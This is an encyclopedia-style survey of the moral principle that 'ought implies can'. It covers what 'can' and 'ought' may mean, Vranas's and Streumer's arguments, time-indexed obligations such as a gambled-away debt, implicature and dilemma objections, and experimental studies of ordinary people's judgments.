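# Whether ought implies can, and how beliefs about feasibility change obligations

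## The principle and the terms it depends on

"Ought implies can" is the principle in moral philosophy that a person has an obligation to do something only if that person can do it. It has the same content as an old Latin maxim, *ad impossibilia nemo tenetur*, which Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, translates as "No-one is bound to do the impossible." Philosophers have appealed to the principle in arguments about free will, moral dilemmas, excuses and, more recently, how much political theories may require of states and citizens. Few reject it outright. As Stern (2004) observed in *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, they disagree mostly about how strong a version the arguments support, and therefore about how much the principle can be used to prove.

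In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, Brennan and Southwood (2007) state the principle as "A ought to X in C only if A can X in C", where A is an agent, X an action and C the circumstances. This entails the contrapositive, "if A cannot X in C, then it is not the case that A ought to X in C". People mostly use the contrapositive, because it lets them reject a demand on the ground that someone is unable to meet it.

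The inference from inability to lack of obligation seems harmless in simple cases. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, Vranas (2018) describes a father, Paul, who cannot currently buy his daughter an apartment in Manhattan, and infers that Paul has no obligation to buy her one. David Copp, whom Bradley quotes, imagines that Aurelia sees a man drowning but cannot rescue him because sharks would attack her before she reached him. Copp thinks her inability is enough to show that morality does not require her to rescue him.

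The same inference is also used against much broader claims. Utilitarianism tells each person to do whatever produces the most welfare overall, counting everyone equally. Stern reports James Griffin's argument that human beings cannot calculate what this demands and are too attached to their own families and projects to act on it, and that a norm so far beyond human capacities is no norm at all. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* lists political claims that might be rejected in the same way: that western states ought to open their borders completely, eliminate severe poverty or cut carbon emissions drastically before it is too late. If feasibility (roughly, what an agent or group can bring about from where it stands) limits what states ought to do, such claims are false whenever what they demand is infeasible. A defender of open borders can respond by denying the principle or by denying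 that states are unable to do what she asks.

### Kant's part in it

The principle is usually attributed to Kant, who did write sentences that amount to it, such as "duty commands nothing but what we can do" in *Religion Within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*. But Stern examined the passages usually cited and found that they are rather few and that Kant argues for the principle in none of them. He also found that Kant reasons in the opposite direction from most of his successors, starting from what morality demands and concluding that human beings must be capable of it. For example, a man threatened with death unless he gives false testimony knows that he ought to refuse, and from this he judges that he can overcome his love of life.

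On Stern's reading, then, Kant did not use findings about human weakness to reduce what the moral law demands. The principle was put to that use later, which is why Gardner (2013), in *Reasons and Abilities*, calls its attribution to Kant "correct but misleading." Logically, someone who faces a demand that seems both binding and impossible can either give up the demand or doubt that it is impossible. The principle does not settle which to do, because that depends on which judgement is more secure.

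Scholars also disagree about what kind of ability Kant meant. According to *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can*, Christine Korsgaard's remarks on Kant commit him to the view that "ought" implies psychological but not physical ability, since nothing guarantees that the world will let people live up to moral standards. Many present-day philosophers hold nearly the reverse.

### What "can" may mean

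The weakest sense of "can" is logical possibility, which requires only that an action involve no contradiction. Nobody can both keep and break the same promise. Physical possibility also requires consistency with the laws of nature, under which people can swim but cannot run faster than light. Van Ackeren and Kühler (2015) point out in *Ethics on Edge?* that a principle requiring only these two kinds of possibility would limit obligation very little. Someone who never learned to swim could still have a duty to swim out to a drowning child, because swimming is physically possible for humans in general.

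So most writers look to the particular agent's abilities, which can be general or specific. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a ball or racquet, still has the ability to serve in one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls this a general ability. When she is standing at the service line with everything she needs, she also has the specific ability, meaning she can serve now.

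*I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) defends a version of the principle in which "can" requires both ability and opportunity. Ability consists of the necessary skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity is a situation that lets the agent use them. A weak chess player may have the ability to beat a stronger one who usually wins, but she has no opportunity to beat somebody who refuses to play. If she does not know how to play, she lacks the ability, even if her hand can move the pieces. She does not need to know that she can win. An agent who wrongly believes she cannot do something can still do it in this sense, so the principle is no ground for dropping the obligation.

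Vranas mentions a woman who has the skill and opportunity to retrieve her wallet from a cesspool but cannot get herself to put her arm in. In his sense of "can", she can do it. But by Ishtiyaque Haji's definition, which *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* quotes, an agent ought to do something only if she is psychologically as well as physically able to do it. Two philosophers can therefore both accept that ought implies can and disagree about whether a person too terrified to act is obligated to act.

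Whether an agent can do something is also separate from how much she would have to sacrifice to do it. Vranas counts an action as one the agent can do even if it would kill her, though it may be unreasonable to expect it of her. Ordinary speech is looser. Van Ackeren and Kühler borrow an example in which a truck hits a student on his way to see his professor and breaks both his legs. People would say that he could not keep the appointment, even if he could have dragged himself to the office in time. A philosopher who distinguishes what someone can do from what is reasonable to ask will say that he could have kept it, but that this would have been too much to ask.

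### Ability and trying

The most prominent theory of ability is the conditional analysis. In its simplest version, someone has the ability to do X if and only if she would do X if she tried to. This fits most everyday cases. David Hume had something like it in mind when he described liberty as a power to move if we choose to move and to rest if we choose to rest, which everyone has who is not a prisoner in chains.

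Requiring that an agent would succeed if she tried is too strict, though. Suppose a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have holed the ball if she had tried. Yet she was presumably able to hole it. One reply is that she kept her general ability but lacked the specific one on that occasion. A more direct reply is to loosen the wording, so that an agent can do X when she would be likely enough to succeed if she tried and did not give up. The putt was likely to go in, and one miss does not change that. The condition about not giving up is needed because someone who stops at the first setback has still tried, but her failure shows little about what she could have done.

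The formula leaves open how likely success must be. Vranas requires no particular likelihood, so his weak chess player counts as able to win, though she would not if the formula set a high threshold.

No threshold removes the best-known difficulty with this analysis. In 1968 Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, but he cannot choose to. The conditional is therefore true of him, but he still seems unable to take one because he can't make the attempt that the analysis takes for granted.

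Philosophers have tried to repair the analysis in several ways. Donald Davidson replaced trying with having beliefs and desires that would make the action reasonable, but Lehrer's character cannot form the desire because of his aversion. In 2017 Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that an agent can do X if there is some "practically available" action such that, if she tried it, she would do X. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they do not explain what makes taking a sweet available to most people but not to Lehrer's character. Another option is to restrict the analysis to non-psychological ability. The encyclopedia objects that the ordinary notion of ability seems to include both psychological and non-psychological ability. That may be right, but it does not settle which kind an obligation requires.

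### What "ought" may mean, and where blame comes in

A pro tanto obligation rests on a genuine reason for acting that other reasons may outweigh. An all-things-considered obligation takes every reason into account. W. D. Ross, who drew this distinction, called the first kind "prima facie". Suppose a man has promised to meet a friend and comes upon a car accident on the way. He can keep the appointment or stop to help the victim, but he cannot do both. All things considered, he ought to help. His promise still counts for something, which is why he owes his friend an explanation afterwards.

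According to van Ackeren and Kühler, writers usually apply "ought implies can" only to all-things-considered obligations, since only these settle what the agent is to do. Vranas makes the stronger claim that the principle also covers pro tanto obligations, so an agent who cannot do something does not have even an outweighed obligation to do it. He means objective obligations, which depend on the facts of the agent's situation and may differ from those she has good evidence for. "Ought" is also used to state ideals or to hold people to account, and the principle may be more plausible for some uses than for others.

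Obligations and abilities both change over time. A teacher who promises at noon to supervise an evening exam takes on a new obligation. A traveller who misses a noon flight can no longer keep her evening appointment. Vranas's principle compares obligation and ability at the same moment, so it allows that the traveller was obligated before noon to keep the appointment. It also entails that she has no such obligation after noon, no matter why she missed the flight, and many critics find this hard to accept.

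Inability bears on both blame and obligation, but the two are different. It seems unfair to blame people for what they could not control. Stern accepts this but denies that much follows from it, because judging an agent differs from judging an act, and a person may be blameless for doing something wrong. The unfairness of blame supports "blame implies can", a weaker claim than the one Griffin needed against utilitarianism. The same doubt applies to Aurelia's case. Copp concludes that she had no duty to rescue the drowning man, but a critic could reply that she had a duty and an excellent excuse for not fulfilling it. She is blameless on either view, so her blamelessness cannot show which is correct.

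### Four versions of a lifeguard

Suppose a swimmer is drowning some distance from a pier, and the lifeguard on duty sees him. She has no rope to throw, and help from elsewhere would come too late. She does not reach him.

In one version, she is chained to the pier. She swims well and wants to go, so she has the general ability to rescue the swimmer but lacks the opportunity. The chain may cancel her obligation, or it may only excuse her for not meeting it. The answer may also depend on whether a stranger chained her there or she locked the chain herself that morning to have a quiet day.

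If she were not chained but had never learned to swim, she could get to the water but would lack the skill. She could not learn in the few minutes available, but she could have learned in the years before she took the job. This version raises the questions of when an agent must have an ability for the obligation to hold, and whether accepting a job can create obligations that the person lacks the skill to meet.

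The lifeguard might instead be a strong swimmer with nothing in her way who is too frightened to enter the water. If she went in, she would very probably bring him back. She can save him on both the conditional analysis and Vranas's account, but Haji's definition may give the opposite result. Southwood discusses a similar case, in which the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish and there are harmless ones in the water. These cases raise the question of whether being unable to bring oneself to act is the kind of inability that limits obligation. In practice, it would also be difficult for anyone, including the lifeguard, to tell this inability apart from not wanting to go.

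Finally, suppose that the sea is too rough for any swimmer, the only boat takes two people to launch, and a bystander is on the pier. Together, he and the lifeguard could launch it easily. Southwood notes that even if each member of a group can do her part, they may not be able to work together in the way the task requires. The lifeguard might be obligated to carry out the rescue, or only to do her half of the launching, or to try to recruit the bystander. Her obligation might also depend on whether she expects him to refuse, and on whether she is right.

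## The view that obligation ends where ability ends

Philosophers who think that obligation ends where ability ends would say that neither the chained lifeguard nor the one who never learned to swim has an obligation to reach the drowning man. Either may have done something wrong earlier, by locking the chain or by taking the job, but that would be a separate wrong. Vranas has defended this view at length.

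### Three premises

Vranas argues that if an agent has an obligation to do something, she can do it, meaning that she has both the ability and the opportunity. The argument has three premises. If she has an obligation to do something, she has a reason to do it. If she has a reason to do it, doing it is one of her potential actions. And if doing it is one of her potential actions, she can do it. Vranas intends each premise as a conceptual truth, like the truth that an uncle is male.

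The first premise is fairly modest, since the reason need not be conclusive. Moral obligations come with moral reasons, and prudential obligations with prudential reasons. If nobody has any real reason to follow the rules of etiquette, Vranas argues, then etiquette imposes no real obligations, although some acts would still be obligatory according to its rules. The third premise is true by definition. If someone cannot lift a truck with her bare hands, then lifting it is not a potential action of hers in Vranas's sense, even if she can imagine it.

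The argument therefore depends on the second premise, which Vranas concedes may be more controversial than the principle he wants to prove. The premise sounds almost like a tautology to him, because reasons for belief attach to things one might believe, so reasons for action must attach to things one might do. But "things one might do" is ambiguous. A reason for action has to be a reason for some action, and lifting a truck is an action. It does not follow that the action must be open to this particular agent now, as the argument requires.

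Vranas supports the premise by considering what would follow without it. If people had a reason to do whatever would be good for them, whether or not they could do it, a mother whose baby lay in front of an approaching train would have a reason to run faster than light. Someone facing a nuclear missile would have a reason to make it vanish by waving at it. If people had an obligation to do whatever a deity commanded, anyone told to drink the Pacific Ocean within a minute would have an obligation to drink it. Vranas thinks these results are plainly false, and so are the theories that imply them. Sinclair's *Promotionalism, Motivationalism and Reasons to Perform Physically Impossible Actions* applies a similar test to theories about how desires give people reasons. On one of these theories, a desire gives someone a reason to do whatever would help to satisfy it. Sinclair counts it against this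 theory that it implies reasons to do physically impossible things.

Because Vranas claims that "ought" conceptually entails "can", he has to explain why "I ought to, but I can't" does not sound like a contradiction. He answers that some conceptual connections are hard to see, and that the three premises break this one into easier steps. People also say that a man ought to feel grateful to the woman who saved his daughter's life, although nobody can produce gratitude at will. Vranas takes this to mean either that the man should act gratefully and cultivate the feeling over time, or that gratitude would be fitting, which does not imply that he is obligated to do anything.

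Another objection relies on the thesis, usually attributed to Hume, that no moral conclusion follows from purely nonmoral premises. If "ought implies can" is a conceptual truth, "she cannot swim out" seems to entail "she has no obligation to swim out". Vranas replies that the same reasoning would count against a much weaker principle, that nobody has an obligation to do what is logically impossible. Even opponents of "ought implies can" tend to accept the weaker principle, so if Hume's thesis conflicts with both, the thesis is too broad.

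Paul Saka objects that if people lack free will, and so can never do anything except what they in fact do, the principle that ought implies can would mean that they always do everything they ought to do. Saka thought this absurd, since murderers obviously fail to do something they ought to do. Vranas answers that the objection works only if agents without free will could still have obligations, which is highly controversial.

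### Reasons to do the impossible

The second premise has a more developed defence. Streumer argued in *Reasons and impossibility* (2007) that there can be a reason for a person to do something only if she can do it. He restated his three arguments in *I Ought to Reply, So I Can* (2018), in reply to Henne, Semler and colleagues. He uses "reason" to mean a consideration that counts in favour of an action and that the person should take into account when she deliberates rationally.

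He begins with the claim that there is a reason for Jane, an ordinary woman, to travel back in time and prevent the crusades, slavery and the two world wars. He takes this to be false. Someone who rejects his principle could explain why by saying that there are no reasons for actions that require time travel. But they would need another exception to deny that Jane has a reason to cross the world within thirty seconds to prevent a plane crash, and another to deny that she has a reason to develop medicines against all known diseases by the end of the week. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, and the simplest explanation of them all is that Jane can't do any of these things.

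Henne, Semler and colleagues think that Jane does have a reason to prevent slavery. They say that if she somehow became able to go back and did prevent it, nobody would claim she had acted without a reason. Streumer can agree, because on his view she would acquire the reason along with the ability. They also accuse him of assuming what he wants to prove. He replies that he starts from the judgement that Jane has no such reason and infers the principle as its best explanation. This reply is fair, but it means his argument has no force for anyone who doesn't share that judgement. Some people may be thinking of a different claim, that it would be very good if Jane prevented slavery, which is true whether or not she can do it.

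In his second argument, Streumer compares people with furniture. He argues that there are no reasons for a table to do anything because tables cannot act, and that there is likewise no reason for a person to perform an action she cannot perform. His critics reply that tables have no reasons because they lack rationality and intentions. Streumer then imagines Kate, who is irreversibly paralysed but still has both. If rationality and intentions were all that mattered, there could be reasons for her to perform very many actions that she cannot perform. He finds it more plausible that her reasons also depend on what she can do.

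The third argument is about deliberation. If there could be reasons to do the impossible, people would have a reason to prevent the crusades, slavery and the world wars, and these caused so much suffering that the reason would outweigh nearly every other. Someone deciding how to spend the afternoon would almost always have to conclude that she should try to travel back in time, which would be pointless. A critic could avoid this by saying that people should try to do only what they can do. But then reasons to do the impossible would never affect a decision, and Streumer doubts that such considerations are reasons at all. This reply depends heavily on his definition of a reason, and it will not convince someone who thinks that a reason is only a consideration in favour of an action, whether or not anyone can use it in deliberating.

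Ulrike Heuer has proposed a narrower exception. She thinks a person can have a reason to do what she cannot do, as long as she can take efficient steps towards doing it. This presumably excludes time travel, since Jane cannot take even a first step. In *Reasons, impossibility and efficient steps*, Streumer (2010) argued that Heuer's examples do not refute his view. A defender could also say that the reason is only a reason to take the steps. Someone who has 60 of the 100 dollars she owes has a reason to hand over the 60, and it isn't clear what we gain by adding that she has a reason to hand over 100.

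### Guidance and fairness

An older argument holds that obligations are supposed to guide action, and that a demand someone cannot meet gives her nothing to act on. Bradley quotes R. M. Hare's example of someone in a boat that a gale is driving on to the French shore. He cannot control where he lands, so if he asks "Shall I land in France?" he may be making a prediction, but he is not deciding. Hare thought that when we cannot deliberate about an action, we also cannot ask whether we ought to do it.

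Vranas imagines a professor who answers this argument. A student who went to the cinema instead of writing a paper tells her at 8:57 that there is no way to hand it in by nine. When the student complains that a moral requirement to hand it in is useless now, the professor replies that it would have been very useful advice yesterday. If an obligation could guide someone while she was still able to meet it, defenders of the argument need to explain why it must keep guiding her until the deadline.

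Hughes (2018) raises a deeper problem for the argument in *Luminosity Failure, Normative Guidance and the Principle ‘Ought-Implies-Can’*. He argues that an obligation can guide only someone who knows that she has it. Suppose Asha ought to give a patient morphine if he is in extreme pain. Sometimes his pain will be just severe enough to count as extreme, but she will not be in a position to know that it is. She then has an obligation that cannot guide her. If some obligations fail to guide because nobody can know about them, then an impossible obligation's failure to guide does not show that it isn't an obligation. A defender might claim instead that an obligation must be able to guide someone who knows about it. That avoids Asha's case, but it is no longer obvious why obligations must have this feature. Hughes (2017) had already argued, in *Guidance, Obligations and Ability*, that the argument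 fails even on its most plausible interpretation.

The argument from fairness is that it makes no sense, or is unfair, to blame or punish people for failing to do what they could not do. Waters (2018) follows David Copp in basing the principle that ought implies can largely on fairness, and also on the role of obligations in deliberation. To show that people have no obligation to do what they can't, and not only that they shouldn't be blamed, a defender has to add that the demand itself is unfair, even if nobody blames them for failing to meet it.

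Kühler (2015), in *Demanding the Impossible*, asks whether demands to do the impossible are conceptually misguided or merely unfair. If they are conceptually misguided, the principle that ought implies can has no exceptions, but if they are only unfair, there may be exceptions where the demand is fair after all. For example, it does not seem very unfair to demand money from a woman who had it yesterday and threw it away.

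Vranas thinks that neither argument establishes his version of the principle. He thinks the same of a third argument, that people withdraw an "ought" when they learn that someone cannot comply. Critics explain this as conversational implicature, which is what people suggest rather than what they strictly say. Vranas also separates blame from obligation. Someone might decide not to rescue a drowning child because he dislikes getting wet, without knowing that sharks would have stopped him. Vranas holds that this person is to blame for his decision but never had an objective obligation to rescue the child. If someone can be to blame without having had such an obligation, facts about when blame is fair are weak evidence about when people have obligations.

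### A debt gambled away

Suppose a woman owes a colleague 100 dollars, due by five o'clock on Friday. She has the money on Thursday morning but loses it in a casino that night. She has no savings, nothing to sell, and nobody who will give her a loan, so on Friday morning she can no longer pay by the deadline.

A defender of the principle can treat the debtor like the traveller who missed her flight, by indexing obligations to times. In Streumer's formulation, it can be true at one time that a person ought to do something later only if, at that first time, she can do it later. On Thursday morning the debtor could pay on Friday, and she had an obligation to do so. She therefore had an obligation on Thursday to avoid anything that would make her fail, and she broke it at the casino. Once the money was gone, her obligation to pay on Friday lapsed. She acquired new obligations to tell her colleague,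 apologise, repay him as soon as she can and perhaps add something for the delay, all of which she is able to meet.

Critics say that the debtor's original obligation continued until the deadline, five on Friday. Both sides agree that such obligations end at some point. Vranas was five minutes late for an appointment at 8:55 on 10 January 1984, and he does not think he is still obligated to keep it. They disagree about whether an obligation like the debtor's ends at the deadline or as soon as she becomes unable to meet it.

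Critics who say the obligation ends at the deadline might explain that after it, nobody could pay on time without changing the past. Streumer argues that this is already true before the deadline. If a man has promised to meet a friend at noon, half an hour's drive away, and is still at home after 11:30, he too could keep his promise only by changing the past. A critic might answer that something extraordinary could still happen before noon. Vranas considers this answer in the case of the student, who might conceivably start typing at superhuman speed at 8:59. He finds it implausible that such a remote possibility gives her an obligation at 8:59 that she no longer has at 9:01.

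Vranas also describes a case in which an obligation seems to end before its deadline. A man has promised to return a friend's rare book by nine in the morning, but he lost it abroad the day before. At 8:30 he gets the chance to buy the only other copy, at a price he can easily afford. His friend would be deeply upset without a copy by nine and would not much mind which one she got. He clearly ought to buy the second copy and give it to her. If he still had the original obligation, he would have one obligation to give her the first copy and another to give her the second, and it seems clear that he does not have both. A critic could say that the man only ever owed her a copy of the book. Vranas claims only that his cases shift the burden of proof to people who think that obligations outlast ability.

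On this account, a lapsed obligation can return, which sounds odd. If a passing friend unexpectedly gives the debtor 100 dollars at three on Friday, she can pay on time again, and the obligation that lapsed on Thursday night returns. Vranas accepts this and compares it to falling into a vegetative state, in which people lose their obligations but may regain some of them if they recover. But if she could have got the money by swallowing her pride and asking the friend for it, she was able to pay all along and her obligation never lapsed.

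### Whether this makes escape too easy

Michael Stocker thought it would be "at best a bad joke" to suggest that someone who has squandered his money no longer ought to repay his debts. A defender of the view can agree. Suppose a woman owes money on Friday and gambles it away on Thursday. She loses only the obligation to repay by Friday, and still has to repay the debt late. The view also doesn't permit her to gamble the money, because until she does, she can still pay on Friday and still has an obligation to. She can escape that obligation only by violating her obligation not to gamble the money.

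This is less reassuring when doing the thing late is worthless or impossible. The student's professor has to submit grades at ten and accepts nothing after nine, so on this view the student has no obligation at 8:57 to hand in a paper. In Vranas's story, Paul was very wealthy when he promised to buy his daughter an apartment in Manhattan if she ever obtained a doctorate. She studied hard because of the promise, but he gambled the money away before she finished and now cannot buy the apartment. He can still apologize, but that would do little to make up for breaking the promise.

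Vranas replies that everyone must admit that people can sometimes get rid of obligations by doing wrong. The student, for example, could get rid of hers by killing the professor. He thinks the important point is that she cannot do so without residue, because she is to blame for what happened and deserves to fail the course.

Critics doubt that Vranas can explain this blame if the obligation had already lapsed. In his example, a man has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine in the morning but boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. People naturally blame him for missing the wedding. Vranas says they blame him because his absence is a bad consequence of boarding the plane, and he is also to blame for boarding. Critics such as Frank Jackson say instead that boarding was wrong because it led him to miss the wedding. But if the woman rings just after he boards and calls the wedding off, he is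 still to blame for boarding, even though he is not to blame for missing the wedding. Similarly, if the colleague had decided on Thursday night to forgive the debt, the debtor would still have done wrong by staking the money.

A debtor who was robbed on Thursday would lose the same obligation as the gambler and acquire the same duty to repay later. But she broke no earlier duty, so Vranas would expect her to express regret and explain what happened, not to apologise as though she had done wrong. A person can owe compensation without having done wrong. For example, a borrower who gets an extension by agreeing to a penalty violates no obligation when the first deadline passes, but she still has to pay the penalty.

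At five on Friday, the creditor may still want to say that the debtor ought to be paying him now. Vranas discusses a similar remark in the wedding case, where the man telephones at 8:57 and the woman says that he ought to be there by nine. She might say much the same at 9:01, when he clearly no longer has the obligation, so she is probably expressing blame or saying what would be fitting. If he asked what he should do, she would tell him to come back as soon as he can. Streumer adds that some related claims stay true after the ability has gone, so the creditor can truly say that the debtor ought to have paid him and that she ought not to have made herself unable to pay. These claims give him most of what he wants, but he has to accept that she broke her obligation on Thursday night and did not break another when the deadline passed.

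Vranas (2024), in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, draws a distinction that may help him. An accountant is responsible for making sure that her company files its tax return by five, and at 4:55 its computer network crashes. It is no longer obligatory for her that the company file by five, since she cannot bring this about. But the tax rule is still in force, and Vranas argues that filing by five could still be obligatory without being obligatory for anyone. Similarly, it might remain obligatory until Friday's deadline that the colleague get his money, even though the debtor has no obligation to provide it. Critics could reasonably see this as a concession, since it allows one kind of "ought" to remain when no one can fulfil it.

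The law may also seem to hold debtors to a deadline whether or not they have the money. Wilmot-Smith argues that legal obligation does not imply ability and that a legal system is better if it allows for impossible obligations. *Legal Obligation and Ability* disputes both claims. Vranas distinguishes having a legal obligation from being liable for what happens. He mentions a driver whose cruise control stuck and made him speed. The court held the driver liable for switching it on, which he could have avoided, and not for failing to switch it off.

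Time-indexing has more trouble with a borrower who promised to repay a colleague by Friday, knowing she could not. She was never able to repay by then, so on this view she was never obligated to. A defender has to say that she did wrong by deceiving her colleague with the promise. That seems right for the borrower, but it is less satisfying for a lifeguard who could not swim but took the job because she never considered whether she would need to. She deceived nobody, so the defender can fault her only for failing to think about what the job involved.

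## The view that obligation can outlast ability

Critics of the principle think that the debtor still ought to pay her colleague at five on Friday, though they don't mean this as advice. In their view, a promise binds her until she keeps it, her colleague releases her or the deadline passes, even if she loses the money. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made the best-known case for this view in a 1984 article, *‘Ought’ Conversationally Implies ‘Can’*. He accepted that people who say someone ought to do something usually suggest that she can, but he denied that this follows from what they say.

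### An appointment missed for a film

In Sinnott-Armstrong's example, Adams promises to meet Brown at six. At five he is at a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place, because he would rather see a film, so he can no longer arrive on time. If "ought" entails "can", it is already false at five that he ought to meet Brown at six. Sinnott-Armstrong found this hard to accept. If Adams rings from the cinema at six, Brown could naturally tell him that he ought to be there by now, even if Brown knows that he can't be. The remark also seems true, since Brown never released Adams from the promise and Adams had nothing more important to do.

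If Brown is right, Sinnott-Armstrong has to explain why so many people think "ought" entails "can". He used the philosopher Paul Grice's idea of conversational implicature. An implicature is something a speaker conveys that is not part of what her words mean. Her listeners work it out by assuming she is trying to be helpful. If she tells them some of the guests have left, they will gather that others are still there, since otherwise she would have said everyone had gone.

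If Adams asks Brown for advice and Brown says that he ought to do something, Adams can infer that Brown thinks Adams can do it, because recommending something impossible would be pointless. But if Brown is complaining that Adams ought to arrive on time, the complaint has a point whether or not Adams still can, so Adams can infer nothing from it about his own abilities.

One test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it without contradicting herself. "Some of the guests have left, and in fact all of them have" is consistent, while "He is a bachelor, and in fact he is married" is contradictory. Brown could say "You ought to be here, though I know you can't be", which sounds much more like the remark about the guests. This suggests that "can" is not part of the meaning of "ought".

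The principle would then be much less useful in arguments, because an implicature affects whether a remark is appropriate, not whether it is true. It would be odd to advise the chained lifeguard to swim out, but her inability would not prove that she has no obligation to. Similarly, if a government really could not open its borders, that would not disprove the claim that it should.

Defenders of the principle that "ought" implies "can" usually reinterpret what Brown says. He may mean that Adams ought to have been there, or he may just be blaming Adams, which is how Vranas understood the similar remark in his wedding case. Streumer (2003), in *Does 'Ought' Conversationally Implicate 'Can'?*, offered a tensed version of the principle and argued that Sinnott-Armstrong is committed to a hybrid view of how "ought" and "can" are related.

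Passing the cancellation test may also show only that a word has some meaning on which the entailment fails. "He is a bachelor, and in fact he is married" is consistent if "bachelor" means a bachelor of arts. Bradley thinks that "ought" has such a meaning too. He imagines a student who has no paper to hand in because of a month-long coma. The professor could still reasonably say that the student ought to hand in the paper by nine, meaning this as a statement of the ideal rather than as advice or blame. A defender of the principle can accept this and reply that it was only ever about obligations.

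*'Ought Implies Can': Not So Pragmatic After All* criticises the implicature theory more directly. It argues that listeners cannot always work out "can" from "ought", and that speakers cannot always, if ever, cancel the implication. It traces both failures to neglect of the contrapositive, the inference from "cannot" to "not obligated". This seems the more serious problem for Sinnott-Armstrong. When people hear about the sharks, they stop advising Aurelia to rescue the drowning man, and many also deny that she has to. An implicature would explain why they stop advising her, but not why they deny the obligation.

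Other philosophers think that "ought" presupposes "can". Kühler (2013), in *Who Am I to Uphold Unrealizable Normative Claims?*, explains this using Peter Strawson's sentence "The king of France is wise". Strawson thought this sentence was neither true nor false, because France has no king. Likewise, if Aurelia cannot rescue the man, it would be neither true nor false that she ought to. But negating a sentence normally preserves its presupposition. Someone who says "The king of France is not wise" still assumes that France has a king. The reason for saying "Aurelia has no obligation to swim out", however, is that she is unable to, so the speaker is not assuming that she can.

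### Obligations that conflict

Moral dilemmas provide a separate argument against the principle. Kühler discusses *Sophie's Choice*, a novel by William Styron that Patricia Greenspan brought into the debate. When Sophie arrives at Auschwitz, she has to choose which of her two children the guards will kill immediately. If she refuses, both will die.

Suppose that Sophie ought to save her first child and also ought to save her second. She can save either one, so neither obligation alone conflicts with the principle that ought implies can. To get a conflict, a critic has to add what philosophers call agglomeration, the premise that if someone ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. It then follows that Sophie ought to save both children. But she can't save both, so the principle implies that she has no such obligation. To avoid this contradiction, someone who believes that Sophie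 has each of the two original obligations must give up either agglomeration or the principle.

A defender of "ought implies can" could give up agglomeration, but many instead deny that there are genuine dilemmas. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*, thought that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything she ought to do. On this view, Sophie has a strong reason to save each child, but her all-things-considered obligation is only to save one or the other. Part of Greenspan's argument for dilemmas is that Sophie's guilt is plausible. The defender can reply that people also feel guilty about harm they could not have avoided, as a careful driver might after hitting a child who ran into the road.

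If "ought" conceptually implies "can", Sophie is making a conceptual mistake when she holds herself to saving both her children, and Kühler thinks it seems insensitive and misguided to describe her as confused. Michael Zimmerman, who defends the principle, distinguishes binding requirements from ideals. An ideal describes a desirable state of affairs without requiring anyone to bring it about, so Sophie can consistently have the ideal of saving both. Perhaps she is then required to come as close to it as she can. Kühler objects that the principle, taken seriously, leaves no room for this requirement, and it is indeed unclear how an ideal that binds nobody could create one. But a defender can base the requirement on something else, since Sophie can save one child and has a very strong reason to do so whether or not she also has an ideal.

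### Stopping someone who cannot stop himself

In *'Ought' and Ability* (2011), Peter Graham based his argument on what other people may do to someone who cannot refrain from causing harm. Suppose, for example, that a surgeon is about to cut up a healthy patient and give his organs to five people who will otherwise die. The surgeon is acting under a compulsion he cannot resist. A bystander can protect the patient only by killing the surgeon. That seems permissible, even though the five will then die too.

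Graham holds that this is permissible because the surgeon would be acting wrongly. If ought implied can, the surgeon would have no obligation to refrain from cutting up the patient, since he can't refrain, and so cutting up the patient would be permissible. The bystander would then be killing one person and letting five others die to prevent something permissible, which is hard to justify. But if the surgeon is acting wrongly, he ought to refrain even though he cannot.

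A defender can reply that people may sometimes use force against someone who is doing nothing wrong. If a sleepwalker is about to stab someone, a bystander may stop him because the victim has a right not to be stabbed. The patient has a similar right, whatever the surgeon is able to do. The other five deaths do not show that the surgeon is acting wrongly either, since a swimmer may rescue a drowning man even if the man's organs would have saved five people.

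This reply depends on the claim that a bystander may kill a sleepwalker to protect someone else, which is more contentious than the claim that she may stop him. Philosophers disagree about whether she may kill one innocent person to protect another. Someone who thinks she may not, but still thinks she may kill the surgeon, must find a difference between the surgeon and an innocent threat, and an obvious candidate is that the surgeon is acting wrongly. Yet the more complete the surgeon's inability is, the more he resembles the sleepwalker and the less clear it is that he is acting wrongly. If his inability is incomplete, a defender of "ought implies can" can say that he is able to refrain after all. Graham's argument works only if a compulsion can remove the surgeon's ability to refrain while leaving him responsible enough to do wrong. Whether there are such compulsions depends partly on whether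 psychological inability counts as inability.

### Asking people who are not philosophers

Sinnott-Armstrong and Vranas both rely on what it would be natural to say about a case, but they disagree about what that shows. Since 2015, several researchers have asked people outside philosophy about such cases.

Buckwalter and Turri (2015), in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment*, reported eight experiments on US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In one experiment, 80 participants read about Walter, who has promised to pick up Brown from the airport. Half read that a serious car accident leaves him physically unable to go, and half that clinical depression leaves him psychologically unable. Participants then chose "the option that best applies" from four, each of which said whether Walter was obligated to pick up Brown and whether he was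 able to. 80% of those who read about the accident and 88% of those who read about depression answered that he was obligated but not able.

Everyone who read about the accident agreed that Walter was "literally unable" to make the trip, but only 32% of those who read about his depression agreed. Most of the answers about depression are therefore weak evidence about inability. The 13 participants who agreed that the depressed Walter was literally unable to go answered much like the rest, and 92% of them still thought he was obligated.

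Buckwalter and Turri found the same pattern when they changed the story. A playground safety worker, Michael, sees broken glass where children play barefoot, but his legs are suddenly paralysed. In this case, 98% of participants said he ought to pick up the glass, and 88% said he had a duty to when the question was about duty. In another story, a man cannot save a drowning girl. The share who thought he ought to save her was 88% when his legs had just become paralysed, 95% when they had been paralysed since birth, and 95% when no human could have swum fast enough to reach her.

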